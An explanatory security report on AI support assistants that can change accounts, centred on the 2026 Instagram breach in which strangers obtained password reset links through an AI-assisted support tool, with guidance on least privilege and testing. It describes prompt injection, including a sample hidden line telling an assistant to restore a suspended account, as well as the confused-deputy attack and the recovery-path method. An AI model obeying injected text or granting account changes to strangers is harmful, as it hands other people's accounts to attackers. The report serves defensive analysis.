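# AI assistants in identity checks, account recovery and moderation: security risks and how to test for them

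## Where platforms use AI assistants and what these can change

An AI assistant on a consumer platform is a language model that talks with users and can act on the platform's systems for them. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Social networks, banks, phone companies and marketplaces now use such assistants in their support channels, and some of these assistants can reset a password, lock a card or cancel a booking without an employee's involvement. Some companies also use AI to judge whether a person owns an account and to decide whether a post or an account breaks the rules.

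Only support staff and moderators used to hold these powers, and fraudsters have long made money by fooling them. AI assistants can also be fooled, and they introduce a few new problems.

### Answering and acting

Many support assistants only answer questions. Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, launched one in June 2026 that *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) describes as a navigational aid that gets customers to what they need in fewer steps. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made an assistant the main support channel for outside programmers. It answers specific questions using Meta's technical documentation and data about the programmer's own app, according to *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (Hutchinson, 2026). Customers of Trust Bank, a digital lender in Singapore, can ask a chatbot how much they spent at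 a given shop or on holiday (*Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking*, The Straits Times, September 2026).

None of this changes an account. An answer can mislead a customer, but the customer decides whether to act on it and can check it or ask a person first. Answers about card spending are also private, so Trust Bank has to know who is asking before its chatbot replies.

An assistant that acts on requests removes the pause between the user getting information and acting on it. Starling Bank in the United Kingdom released such an assistant to personal current account holders on 20 March 2026. The Paypers' *Starling Bank introduces agentic AI assistant* (2026) contrasts it with most British banking chatbots, which return information for the user to act on. Starling's assistant sets up a recurring transfer itself, so if it misreads the request, the transfer exists until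 somebody notices. The two kinds of assistant may look identical in the chat window, because the difference is in which systems the company has connected them to.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user writes, "I can't get into my old email any more. Please send the reset link to this new address." Companies design the recovery process differently, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. The app sends the message to the platform's server, together with what the platform knows about the session: whether the person has logged in, which account the request concerns, which device it comes from and roughly where that device is.
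2. A program on the server assembles the prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives. The prompt holds the platform's instructions, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and often some data from the account.
3. The model produces text. This may be a reply to the user, or it may be a tool call, a request to another program to do something. Here the tool call would name the function that sends reset links, the account and the new address.
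4. Ordinary software reads the tool call and hands it to the account system. At this point the platform can insert a fixed check, a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model and that no conversation can change. One such rule would refuse any address that the account did not already have on file.
5. The account system sends the link. When the person who receives it chooses a new password, the system writes that password to the account record, and the old one stops working.
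6. The result of the tool call goes back into the prompt, and the model composes a reply such as "I've sent you a link."

The model has no direct access to the account record and only writes the text of a request. The account system has no access to the conversation and receives little more than an account name, an address and the assistant's own credentials. If those credentials permit the operation and there is no check at the fourth step, the operation goes through. A statement from the model such as "I have confirmed your identity" proves nothing unless another program confirmed it and the account system can read the result.

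### Terms from security

Authentication means establishing who is making a request. A support service authenticates a customer when it sends a code to the phone number on file and the customer types it back. Authorisation means deciding whether that person is entitled to what they request. For example, a customer authenticated as the second cardholder on an account may block their own card but may not close the account. A system can identify a person correctly and still grant a request they have no right to make.

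Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. For instance, a customer who enters the right password before contacting support must also enter a code from an authenticator app on their phone.

Social engineering means using deception or persuasion to get a person or an assistant to grant something. For example, a caller might pretend to be stranded abroad with a stolen phone and beg the support desk to send the login code to a friend's number. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, expects more social engineering against chatbots. In comments published in June by the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), he said AI bots are as eager to help and as open to trickery as human support employees.

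Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a scammer whose account a platform has suspended might attach a document to the appeal with a hidden line telling the assistant to mark the case as resolved and restore the account. A human reviewer would find the line odd, but a model may simply follow it. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives the platform's instructions, the user's message and the text of an attachment as a single sequence, which it uses to predict the next fragment.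 David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability.

The last term, the confused deputy, describes a program with more privileges than its user, who gets the program to misuse them. An assistant that can change the email address on any account becomes a confused deputy when a stranger asks it to change yours and it does. A plain request is enough if nothing behind the conversation checks that the account belongs to the person asking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that a company that connects tools to a model should assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to those tools. On that view, filters for suspicious messages help somewhat, but the main protection is ordinary code that limits what the tools will do.

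### Why account recovery is sensitive

Account recovery restores access for people who can no longer log in because they have forgotten the password, lost the phone that receives their login codes, or had an intruder change the email address on the account. These people lack the normal proof of identity, so the platform has to accept other evidence. Someone attempting an account takeover (gaining control of another person's account) also lacks the password and gives the same explanation.

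Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes a recovery process that uses other evidence, such as recognition of a person's usual device and familiar locations, and an optional selfie video. Each of these is some evidence of identity, but none is secret in the way that a password is. For example, a person's home town is often public, and an attacker can route a connection through it.

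An attacker needs only one way in and will choose the easiest, so a strong login gives little protection if the recovery path is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on the login succeeds once in 100,000 tries and an attack on the recovery path once in 100, independently of each other. Someone who tries both once gets in with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001) × (1 − 0.01), or about 1.001%. Making the login ten times stronger lowers this only to about 1.0001%, while making recovery ten times stronger lowers it to about 0.1%.

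Likewise, 2FA does not protect an account if an attacker can use the recovery path to replace the phone number or switch 2FA off. The Instagram breach of April and May 2026 went through this kind of recovery path. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) reports that it may have exposed 20,225 accounts.

Platforms cannot just make account recovery very strict, because real owners then lose their accounts for good. Meta reported in December 2025 that the relative success rate of hacked account recovery had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could describe a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. It also covers only successful recoveries, and Meta did not report alongside it how many outsiders got through the easier process.

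### Meta's rollout of 19 March 2026

The December 2025 announcement also previewed an AI support assistant, which Meta was then testing on Facebook. Meta (2026) announced the wide release on 19 March in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. Meta added the assistant to the Facebook and Instagram apps, and to the help centres on desktop, in every country where its general chatbot, Meta AI, was available. The company promised help with problems "from start to finish".

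On both Facebook and Instagram, logged-in users could ask the assistant anything about support. On Facebook, it could also act for them. Meta said it would add such actions to Instagram "in the future", and in September 2026 its *Customer support* page still described them as coming soon. The table combines the actions listed in the announcement and on that page.

| Action on Facebook | What it changes |
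|---|---|
| Reset a password | The secret that opens the account |
| Change contact information | Potentially, where later codes, alerts and reset links go |
| Set up two-factor authentication | The second proof that later logins will need |
| Manage privacy, notification and profile settings | Who can see the account's content, what alerts the owner gets, and how the profile looks |
| Report a scam, an impersonation or harmful content | Opens a case against another user's post or account |
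| Explain a removal, show appeal options, track an appeal | Nothing in itself, though the user may go on to request a review |

The changes in the first three rows determine who controls the account. Setting up 2FA protects the rightful owner, but an intruder who sets it up after changing the password and contact details uses that same protection to lock the owner out.

Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, "starting with select cases in the US and Canada", and planned to add more countries and more kinds of access problem. On Instagram, the assistant was therefore helping some locked-out users before it could change settings for users who had logged in. Locked-out users are the harder group to start with from a security standpoint, because they cannot prove who they are by logging in. Meta gave no reason for this order. Demand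 may explain it, since locked-out users are stuck without help, while anyone who can log in can change a setting themselves.

### Identity checks and moderation at Meta

Platforms also use AI systems other than the assistant, and it helps to distinguish between them. Meta says that its "systems" in general recognise devices and locations, and does not attribute this to the assistant. One program may score the evidence of identity while another holds the conversation. Security then depends on whether the account system enforces the score as a condition or the model just receives it as more text.

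Meta reported in March that, in early tests, AI had prevented an account takeover by detecting a combination of access from a new location, a new password and profile edits. A human reviewer might have found each change harmless on its own. However, a genuine recovery looks roughly the same when the owner has moved house or is travelling, so a platform that runs both takeover detection and account recovery systems has to reconcile them.

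In moderation, the assistant only takes reports, explains why Meta removed something and shows the user how to appeal. Other systems handle the decisions to remove content. Meta plans to deploy them over the next few years, once they consistently perform better than its current methods, and says early tests already show fewer mistakes. It expects them to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. Meta says people will keep "a key role" in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to law enforcement, but that wording does not commit it to a human decision in every case. Meta had already introduced AI assistance for eligible appeals by December 2025.

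Even if this kind of moderation model never chats with users, it processes what they write. If it is a language model, a post or profile can carry a prompt injection just as a chat message can.

### Deployments elsewhere

Among the other industries, banks have moved furthest, mostly with actions inside an app that the customer has already unlocked. Starling's assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model, takes voice or text instructions to set up savings goals with automatic transfers, organise bill payments and divide money between spending pots. The Paypers reported that customers have to opt in. In July 2026, Visa announced an assistant that banks can add to their own apps under their own brand. Cardholders can lock a card or set alerts within the conversation. According to The Straits Times, DBS in Singapore planned to let retail customers ask its chatbot to block or replace a card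 and to request fee waivers from as early as November 2026, after giving corporate customers the feature in July.

An assistant that customers use after logging in to an app is less likely to help an impostor than one that serves people who cannot log in. Because the app has already authenticated the customer, the main remaining risks are that the assistant does something the customer is not authorised to request, or takes the wrong action for a genuine customer. An outsider can still influence the assistant by using the customer's unlocked phone or by writing text that the assistant reads, such as the reference line on an incoming payment.

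*‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* (Shibu, 2026) reports that voice AI answers about half of all customer service calls at T-Mobile in the United States, and that AI handles more than 200,000 conversations a day. The figures come from a conference talk by Julianne Roberson, the company's director of AI engineering. Roberson spoke of resolving common issues on the spot, but the report does not list which account changes the voice system can make. This matters especially for a phone company because many other platforms send login and recovery codes by text message, so whoever gets a phone number moved to a new SIM card also gets the codes.

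Airbnb, the marketplace for holiday lodging, started with a support agent that works out which reservation a user means and can cancel it. The company quietly introduced it in the United States in April 2025. The task is easy to get wrong, and it needs care because, as CEO Brian Chesky said, "the stakes are high" (Shibu, 2025, *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky Says Customer Service Is the Company’s ‘Hardest Problem.’*). A cancellation also affects the host, who took no part in the chat. For the first half of 2027, Airbnb plans a broader agent to change reservations, resolve payment issues and help with refunds and rebooking, according to the shareholder letter quoted in Perez's *Airbnb says it’s launching an AI travel agent* (November 2026). As the company advertises, an outside agent cannot easily do these things, because they require privileges inside Airbnb's own systems.

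Of these companies, only Meta has described an assistant for people who have lost access to their accounts. The actions Meta lists affect account credentials, while those the banks and Airbnb list affect money, cards and bookings.

### Why platforms adopt them

Earlier support was often bad, and Meta has acknowledged that it "hasn't always met expectations". Krebs on Security quoted the security blog Cybersecguru on Instagram's "notoriously poor human support infrastructure" and on recoveries that can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. For someone facing that wait, an assistant that replies in seconds is an improvement. Meta says its assistant typically responds in under five seconds and that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. This is weak evidence of quality, because people choose whether to give feedback and a fast reply may not solve the problem.

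The other motive is cost. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, says that TP, a global call centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost reduction. It also says that the chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. Airbnb has reported that its support cost per booking fell by more than 17% in a year. Sostav's *Airbnb автоматизировала 40% обращений в поддержку с помощью ИИ*, a Russian trade report on the third quarter of 2026, attributes the drop to improvements in the assistant.

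Part of Meta's saving would come from relying less on outside moderation firms. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* noted that the March rollout came a week after Reuters reported plans to lay off 20% or more of Meta's workforce, partly to offset spending on AI. A Meta spokesperson in Ireland called the Reuters story speculative.

Employment figures give a rough measure of how far the shift has gone. Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses workforce data, found global call centre headcount 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. In the firm's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing does not show how much of it AI caused.

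However, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in August that overseas call centre employment was still climbing fast. Some offshore centres can grow while global employment falls, but Revelio Labs also found call centre work stalling or shrinking in middle-income countries, so the two accounts are not fully consistent. Even a fall of about 5% from the peak leaves most of the human workforce in place, and many platforms will for now run assistants and human support desks side by side.

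## The Instagram account recovery breach of 2026

Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, strangers used an AI-assisted support tool to obtain password reset links for other people's Instagram accounts. Meta said 20,225 people were affected. Much of the detail is public because US states require companies to report such breaches, and some state attorneys general publish the reports. The sources disagree about the breach's dates and size, and most of all about whether the AI was at fault.

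### How a stranger obtained a reset link

The fullest official account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. Meta's High Touch Support (HTS) tool helped people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. They could ask HTS to send a password reset link to an email address they provided. The system should have rejected the request if that address differed from the one on the account, but a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path" caused it to send the link anyway. A stranger could then use the link to choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

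This is the request from the six-step example above, and the comparison that failed is the fixed check at its fourth step.

Most press reports say the attackers used the Meta AI support assistant from the March rollout. Meta's letter does not use that name, and an internal document refers to an experiment called "IG Forgot Password Chat". Meta has not explained how the three are related. They could be one product or several entrances to the same recovery system. If they are separate entrances, closing one would leave the others open.

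An intruder who got into an account could read information including the owner's contact details, date of birth and direct messages. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, says that an intruder may also have reached Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. Direct messages also contain what other people wrote to the owner, and Meta's count of affected users does not include them.

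### The victims and the trade in short usernames

The best-known victim was the Instagram account of the Obama White House, dormant since 2017. At the end of May it began posting messages that derided President Trump and said the White House was under Shiite control, Isaac and Tan (2026) reported in The New York Times (*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). The account of John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, posted pro-Iranian messages. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report of the breach, listed the cosmetics chain Sephora among the victims. Others said they had lost accounts, including the security researcher Jane Wong and, according to Android Authority, a director of product management at Meta.

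The evidence that hackers used the support tool is stronger for some of these takeovers than for others. The internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw list a senior Space Force official and the home security company SimpliSafe among the affected accounts. Meta confirmed that the Obama account was hacked but disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). It remains unclear whether they did, since the hackers had a reason to claim that their technique had worked on the most famous victim.

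Most of the money was in short, simple usernames, such as common forenames and country names, though defacing a famous account brings publicity. Instagram's earliest users claimed these usernames, and collectors buy them on a grey market. Thieves used to get them by phishing the owner or bribing phone company employees to move the owner's number to another SIM card. A support tool that sends out reset links makes the theft much easier.

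The price estimates are rough. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers' Telegram channel linked to material that put the resale value of the usernames they had taken at more than $500,000. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* gives a combined market value of over $1 million for just two of them. Both figures are valuations that circulated among sellers and observers, and neither report documents a sale at such a price. The internal documents give a firmer measure of the trade, showing that the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts changed hands in the hack. If all of these were among the roughly 20,000 accounts the intruders entered, at least one in six breached accounts lost its username.

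Victims needed a fast response because a buyer could have the account name within minutes. Users told 404 Media that they had found no way to get their case to a human. The Decoder, citing the security blog Cybersecguru, reported that Meta's manual review took days.

### Shutdown, notices and promises

Meta says it discovered the flaw on Sunday, 31 May, and responded the same day by disabling the support tool and cancelling every unused reset link that the faulty path had produced. It also put all potentially affected accounts behind a checkpoint that required proof of identity, and told the users to choose new passwords.

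Krebs on Security reported that word of the exploit began to spread across several Telegram channels on the same Sunday. Meta did not say in its letter what alerted it, but the timing suggests that it was this publicity. By then the faulty path had been open for 45 days, counting the first and the last. The 20,225 accounts average about 450 a day, though the daily number probably rose steeply towards the end. Monitoring how often reset links went to addresses new to the account could have shortened this period.

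On Monday, 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone wrote on X that the company had resolved the issue. The letters to attorneys general followed on Friday. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* made the total public. Meta's notice to users is dated 12 June, but the Maine listing says users were notified on 19 June. Some users had learned earlier that something was wrong, because Instagram had begun sending them password reset messages. Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

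In its letter to Nebraska, Meta promised that before relaunching the tool it would repair the check so that it compares the email address with existing account information before any password reset begins. Meta also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across all its platforms. The letter describes the repair as future work, so Stone's "resolved" on 1 June meant that Meta had switched the tool off but had not yet repaired it. By 12 June, Meta was telling users that it had fixed the bug.

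The internal documents suggest a narrower response than Meta's letter does. According to Isaac and Tan, they record a decision to "leave all products on" and pause only the "IG Forgot Password Chat" experiment, leaving all other entry points available. The two accounts are compatible if that experiment was the only way to reach the faulty code, but pausing it would not have been enough if another entry point also led there. Android Authority reported that members of one Telegram channel complained at the time that Meta had only removed an entrance. Meta said in its letter that disabling the tool took the vulnerable path out of production, and nobody has published evidence against that.

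### Conflicting accounts

Meta told Maine that the breach began on 17 April. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March, and Cybersecguru traced the first mention to late March. Isaac and Tan's article dates the hackers' discovery to May, but one of its photo captions says March.

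The 17 April date is better supported because it comes from a company lawyer's filing with a state authority, and only Meta has the logs. The March reports are second-hand, and neither Engadget nor The Decoder reproduced the messages. Late March is still plausible because Meta had just begun to offer the assistant to some people who could not log in. People may have discussed the method before anyone used it widely, or the early messages may have concerned a different weakness. Meta has not said how it arrived at 17 April, which may be the day the faulty code went live or the date of the earliest reset it could trace.

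Sources differ on when the breach ended. Cybersecguru reported that the wave of prominent takeovers started on Friday, 29 May, and that Meta issued an emergency fix the same evening. Meta's letter and the Maine listing both date the discovery two days later. Meta could hardly have fixed the flaw before discovering it, though an engineer could have blocked something on Friday before the company understood the whole problem. The official date is again the stronger evidence, but Meta had some reason to prefer a later date, because an earlier discovery would have meant a longer delay before it told its users.

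On Tuesday, 2 June, after the announced fix, more users said that they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the exploit still worked, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by The Next Web. Neither is strong evidence. Some users may only then have noticed a theft from the weekend, and others may have been locked out by Meta's own checkpoint, which required owners to prove who they were. The Telegram members were selling stolen names and benefited if buyers believed more were coming. However, Cybersecguru described a second method, which used Facebook's recovery process and which Meta had not yet blocked. If that method worked, some of the later complaints could be genuine without contradicting Meta's statement about the first. Meta's filings do not mention the second method.

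**Two-factor authentication (2FA).** The public evidence strongly suggests that the attack failed against accounts with 2FA. Meta wrote in its letter that after a reset, the intruder could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. The hackers who released the video of the exploit also said that it failed against accounts with a second factor, and they had no reason to understate a method they were advertising. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code by text message, the weakest kind of 2FA that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped it. However, Engadget reported on 1 June that the hackers could take accounts protected by 2FA, and The Decoder wrote that they had bypassed it entirely. These early reports may have arisen because the tool sent a reset link without asking for the second factor, which Instagram required only at the login that followed.

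**Selfie videos.** The blog Cybersecguru also claimed that when Instagram asked for proof of identity, attackers passed the check with AI-generated selfie videos of the victims. No other source supports this claim, and neither Meta's letter nor its notice to users mentions selfies. Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026) explains that Instagram asks for a video of the user turning their head if the account contains photos of them, and that Meta prefers this method because people can digitally alter photographs and identity documents. If attackers can forge the videos too, that reason no longer holds. Passing the check with a forged video would also be a separate failure from the one Meta described, in which a stranger needed only an email address. The claim is weak evidence that anyone defeated Instagram's selfie check, but it is a reason to test such checks against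 synthetic video.

The videos of the main exploit are better supported. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in one had received the message from Instagram, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

### How many accounts, and where

The Maine listing gives 20,225 people, while the headline figure in The New York Times is 34,000 accounts. These figures do not conflict. According to the internal documents, about 34,000 accounts were affected, and intruders breached 20,000 of them. The 20,000 figure is evidently the Maine total, rounded.

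Meta's letter helps to explain the gap. Meta counted a user as potentially impacted only if someone reset the password through the tool, the account had no 2FA, and an outsider probably got in. The other 14,000 or so accounts must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. 2FA will have stopped some intruders at the login, and some of the links may never have been used, but Meta has not published the breakdown. The smaller figure is the better measure of harm to users, but the larger one is probably closer to the number of times the check failed, since sending a link to a stranger is a failure even if the stranger doesn't get into the account.

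Reports have called 20,225 both a minimum and a maximum. The newsletter *this week in security* wrote "at least", and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) used both descriptions. In its letter, Meta describes the count of 37 users in Nebraska as "an upper bound", because some of the people who reset a password through the tool may have been the rightful owners. The total is very likely an upper bound too, if Meta counted everyone in the same way. The number of real victims would then lie between the 3,500 or more who lost their usernames and 20,225.

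It is also unclear whether the total is worldwide. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats all 20,225 users as being in the United States, but Maine's form requires only the total number of people affected and doesn't specify a country. The estimate below uses the two state figures to test this roughly. It assumes that the breach affected every state in proportion to its population, and it uses rounded populations, with 340 million for the whole country.

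| State | Users affected | Population | Users per million | Implied US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 30 | 1.4 million | 21.4 | about 7,300 |
| Nebraska | 37 | 2.0 million | 18.5 | about 6,300 |
| Both together | 67 | 3.4 million | 19.7 | about 6,700 |

On this estimate, only about a third of the 20,225 affected users lived in the United States. The two states' counts are so small that chance alone could put the US total between roughly 5,200 and 8,500. If all 20,225 had lived in the United States, the two states together should have had about 202 affected users, three times as many as Meta reported.

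The assumption of even spread is weak because thieves looked for short names and prominent owners, which may be scarcer in Maine and Nebraska than in California or New York. This difference could raise the US total considerably, but it would have to be very large to account for a factor of three. The overall total therefore probably includes many people outside the United States. This is a little surprising, since Meta had begun offering the assistant to locked-out users only in the United States and Canada, and adding Canada's 41 million people at the same rate brings the estimate to just 7,500. But people using the assistant in those two countries may still have been able to name accounts that belonged to people elsewhere.

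### The dispute over the cause

Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and attributed the breach to the separate code path. Stone told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". By this account, the model correctly passed on a request, and the software behind it failed to compare two email addresses. A plain web form connected to the same software would have allowed the same breach.

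Others have blamed the language model. The Decoder called the attack essentially a prompt injection. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, also called it a form of prompt injection and expected more such attacks as services launch chatbots without enough protection, according to The Guardian, as relayed by bzh.life in *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* (2026). In *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026), a response to Stone's first statements, the security technologist Bruce Schneier doubted that Meta could fix the problem so easily.

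The programmer Simon Willison (2026) disagreed with the label, writing in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that the attack "hardly even qualifies" for it. His advice was "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!"

Based on what is public, Willison's position is stronger. HTS was meant to send reset links to people who asked for them, and the attackers did just that. Nothing in Meta's letter suggests that they had to persuade the model to break a rule. The conclusion would change if Meta had instructed the model to compare the addresses itself and the attackers had persuaded it to skip this step. Only Meta can check this, because it has not published the prompt or the conversation logs.

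Cybersecguru's description of the breach as a confused deputy problem fits the known facts best, because HTS could trigger links for any account without a check on who owned it. The blog also said that the safeguard was missing from the path the AI could call, which is close to what Meta told Nebraska. The blog and Meta differ mainly over what "the tool" includes. If it includes only the conversational part, Meta may well be right that it worked properly. But for a user who has lost an account, the tool is the whole process from the chat window to the new password, which did not work.

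The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making the change. A careful agent probably would have, but one who relied on the same broken check could also have sent the link. An employee might at least have wondered why so many people wanted their links sent to new addresses, whereas a chatbot that handles each conversation separately has no information about the other requests.

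These readings lead to different tests. If Meta is right, testers should bypass the conversation and send the account system a request with the wrong email address, which it must refuse every time; this test would have exposed the bug. If the problem is prompt injection, testers should red-team the conversation itself with many wordings and forms of pressure. This measures how often attacks succeed, but it can't prove that no wording works. If the assistant is a confused deputy, testers need to list everything its credentials permit and check whether the account system verifies the user's right to each item. Willison's objection comes before any test, because it concerns whether one conversation should ever be enough to take over an account.

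A company that is unsure which interpretation is correct should start with the account system. If the system had compared the addresses correctly, it would have stopped these attacks whether the strangers asked plainly or skillfully manipulated the model. Training the model to be more suspicious would have left the flaw in the account system for someone else to find. Schneier's doubt is reasonable for language models in general, but correcting the address comparison would fix this particular flaw.

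If the tool sends links only to an address already on file, as Meta promised, it cannot help rightful owners who have lost access to that mailbox. According to Infobae, Instagram's ordinary recovery process lets them provide a new, secure address, but they cannot regain access until Instagram has reviewed their selfie video. The hardest cases would therefore still depend on an identity check, which may have its own weaknesses.

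### Lawsuits, regulators and a relaunch

By early December 2026, no lawsuit or regulatory action over the breach appeared to have become public. Complaints about stolen Meta accounts predate HTS. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general urged the company to review how it protected users from takeovers and from being unfairly locked out (NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta* (2024) summarises their letter). That September, Isgur's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) accused Meta of breaking its own terms of service by letting hackers steal hundreds of thousands of Facebook accounts. Later plaintiffs could cite more specific evidence, Meta's written statement that its system failed to verify an email address.

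Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of HTS either. In September 2026, a Meta page still listed the assistant as available to logged-out users in "select cases" in the United States and Canada, but the wording had not changed since before the breach, so the page may have been out of date. In December, Meta's *Account recovery & support* promoted an assistant that could update settings and resolve issues "from start to finish", but did not mention it as a way for locked-out users to regain access. Infobae's guide of late November, which draws on Meta's help centre, directs these users to a web page for hacked accounts, a login link or the selfie video. These sources suggest that the tool was still off, or at least that Meta was no longer advertising it. Meta has not published the results of the review that it promised in June.

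## Deciding which actions the assistant may take

A company that builds a recovery tool like HTS chooses which of its systems to connect to the conversation. Restricting these connections limits the damage more reliably than any instruction in the prompt, because nobody can talk an assistant into an action that its tools and credentials do not allow. However, the limits that stop strangers also stop owners who have lost their phone or mailbox.

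### Listing and grading the actions

The list can start with the tool descriptions in the prompt, but the assistant's credentials may permit operations that no description mentions. The company therefore also needs a list of every operation the account system would accept from those credentials. The assistant does not need any operation that appears only on the second list. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from an open-source security community, describes how such unneeded permissions accumulate. Developers try out a plugin, replace it and forget to disconnect the old one, or they choose a plugin for reading documents that can also delete them.

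Broad tools need to be split up, because one such as "update profile settings" might cover both a display name and the email address that receives reset links. The list of permitted actions should also include indirect effects. An assistant that only takes reports can in effect disable accounts if another system acts on those reports automatically. The list needs regular updating because assistants can gain new actions. Meta, for example, said in March that its assistant could act on "a growing set of requests".

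The table grades six actions by what would happen if a stranger obtained them and the platform had no other safeguards.

| Action | Harm | Reversible? | Speed of harm | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule | Low | Yes, with a correction | Slow, since the user must act on it | There is no owner to harm, and the user can check the published rule |
| Send a reset link to the address on file | Low, unless the stranger can read that mailbox | Yes, the platform can cancel an unused link | Minutes | Yes, the link arrives in their mailbox |
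| Add a new email address | High | Often, if the owner still has the old address | Minutes | Only if the platform writes to the old address |
| Remove 2FA | High once the stranger also has a password or reset link | The setting is, but not what an intruder did meanwhile | Immediate | Probably not, because logging in still works |
| Disclose personal data | Medium to high, depending on the data | No | Seconds | No, because nothing in the account changes |
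| Disable an account | High, especially for a business | Usually, but an appeal takes time | Immediate | Yes, at the next login |

A platform can rely on correcting mistakes afterwards when it can undo the action and the account owner will notice in time. Sending a link to the address on file meets both conditions. Disclosing data can't be undone, and the owner won't notice in time, so any protection has to come before the disclosure. A stranger who obtains a date of birth this way may also be able to use it to pass the next identity check.

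The grade for adding a new email address depends on what the platform confirms first. According to The Decoder, the Instagram attackers received an eight-digit code at the address they had supplied, and then a reset link. Such a code shows that the requester can read mail at the new address, but not that they own the account, so an attacker can pass the check with their own mailbox.

Sequences of actions also need to be graded. For example, the Instagram intruders would have got past 2FA too if they had been able to get it removed in the same conversation.

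An owner whose account is being stolen wants the thief stopped at once, and disabling the account can do that. A temporary freeze that preserves the username and data should have a separate, lower risk grade than permanent removal, though a stranger could still use it to harass someone.

Speed also determines how many accounts one mistake can affect. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes four exchanges of five seconds each. One script could try 4,320 accounts a day, while an employee who spends ten minutes on each call could handle at most 144. OWASP recommends rate limits for this reason, but classes them as a way to reduce damage because they do not prevent the first wrong action.

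### Least privilege and fixed checks

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the general weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong, whatever the cause. It names three usual causes of this weakness: tools with functions the job does not require, credentials that grant more access than the job requires, and high-impact actions that go ahead without independent approval.

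Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in the announcement that the experts' judgement matched the incident record most clearly on this risk. The ranking does not measure losses, and Zenity benefits from concern about the problem because it sells security for AI agents. But the Instagram breach fits this category, because HTS could trigger a reset on other people's accounts without the owner's approval.

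The remedy for the first two causes is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access that its job requires. A password-reset tool needs only the account name as input, because the account system can look up the stored address and send the link there. If the tool call has no field for an address, a stranger can't supply one, and there is no comparison that a bug could skip. A company may still want to ask for the address as a small test of the requester's knowledge. It should then compare the typed address with the stored one and send the link only to the stored one. Sending links only to the stored address doesn't affect owners who can read their old mailbox, but it shuts out those who can't.

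OWASP also advises running each action with the rights of the particular user who asked for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly states that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. This is manageable when a bank's customer has logged in, but a locked-out user has no session whose rights the assistant could use.

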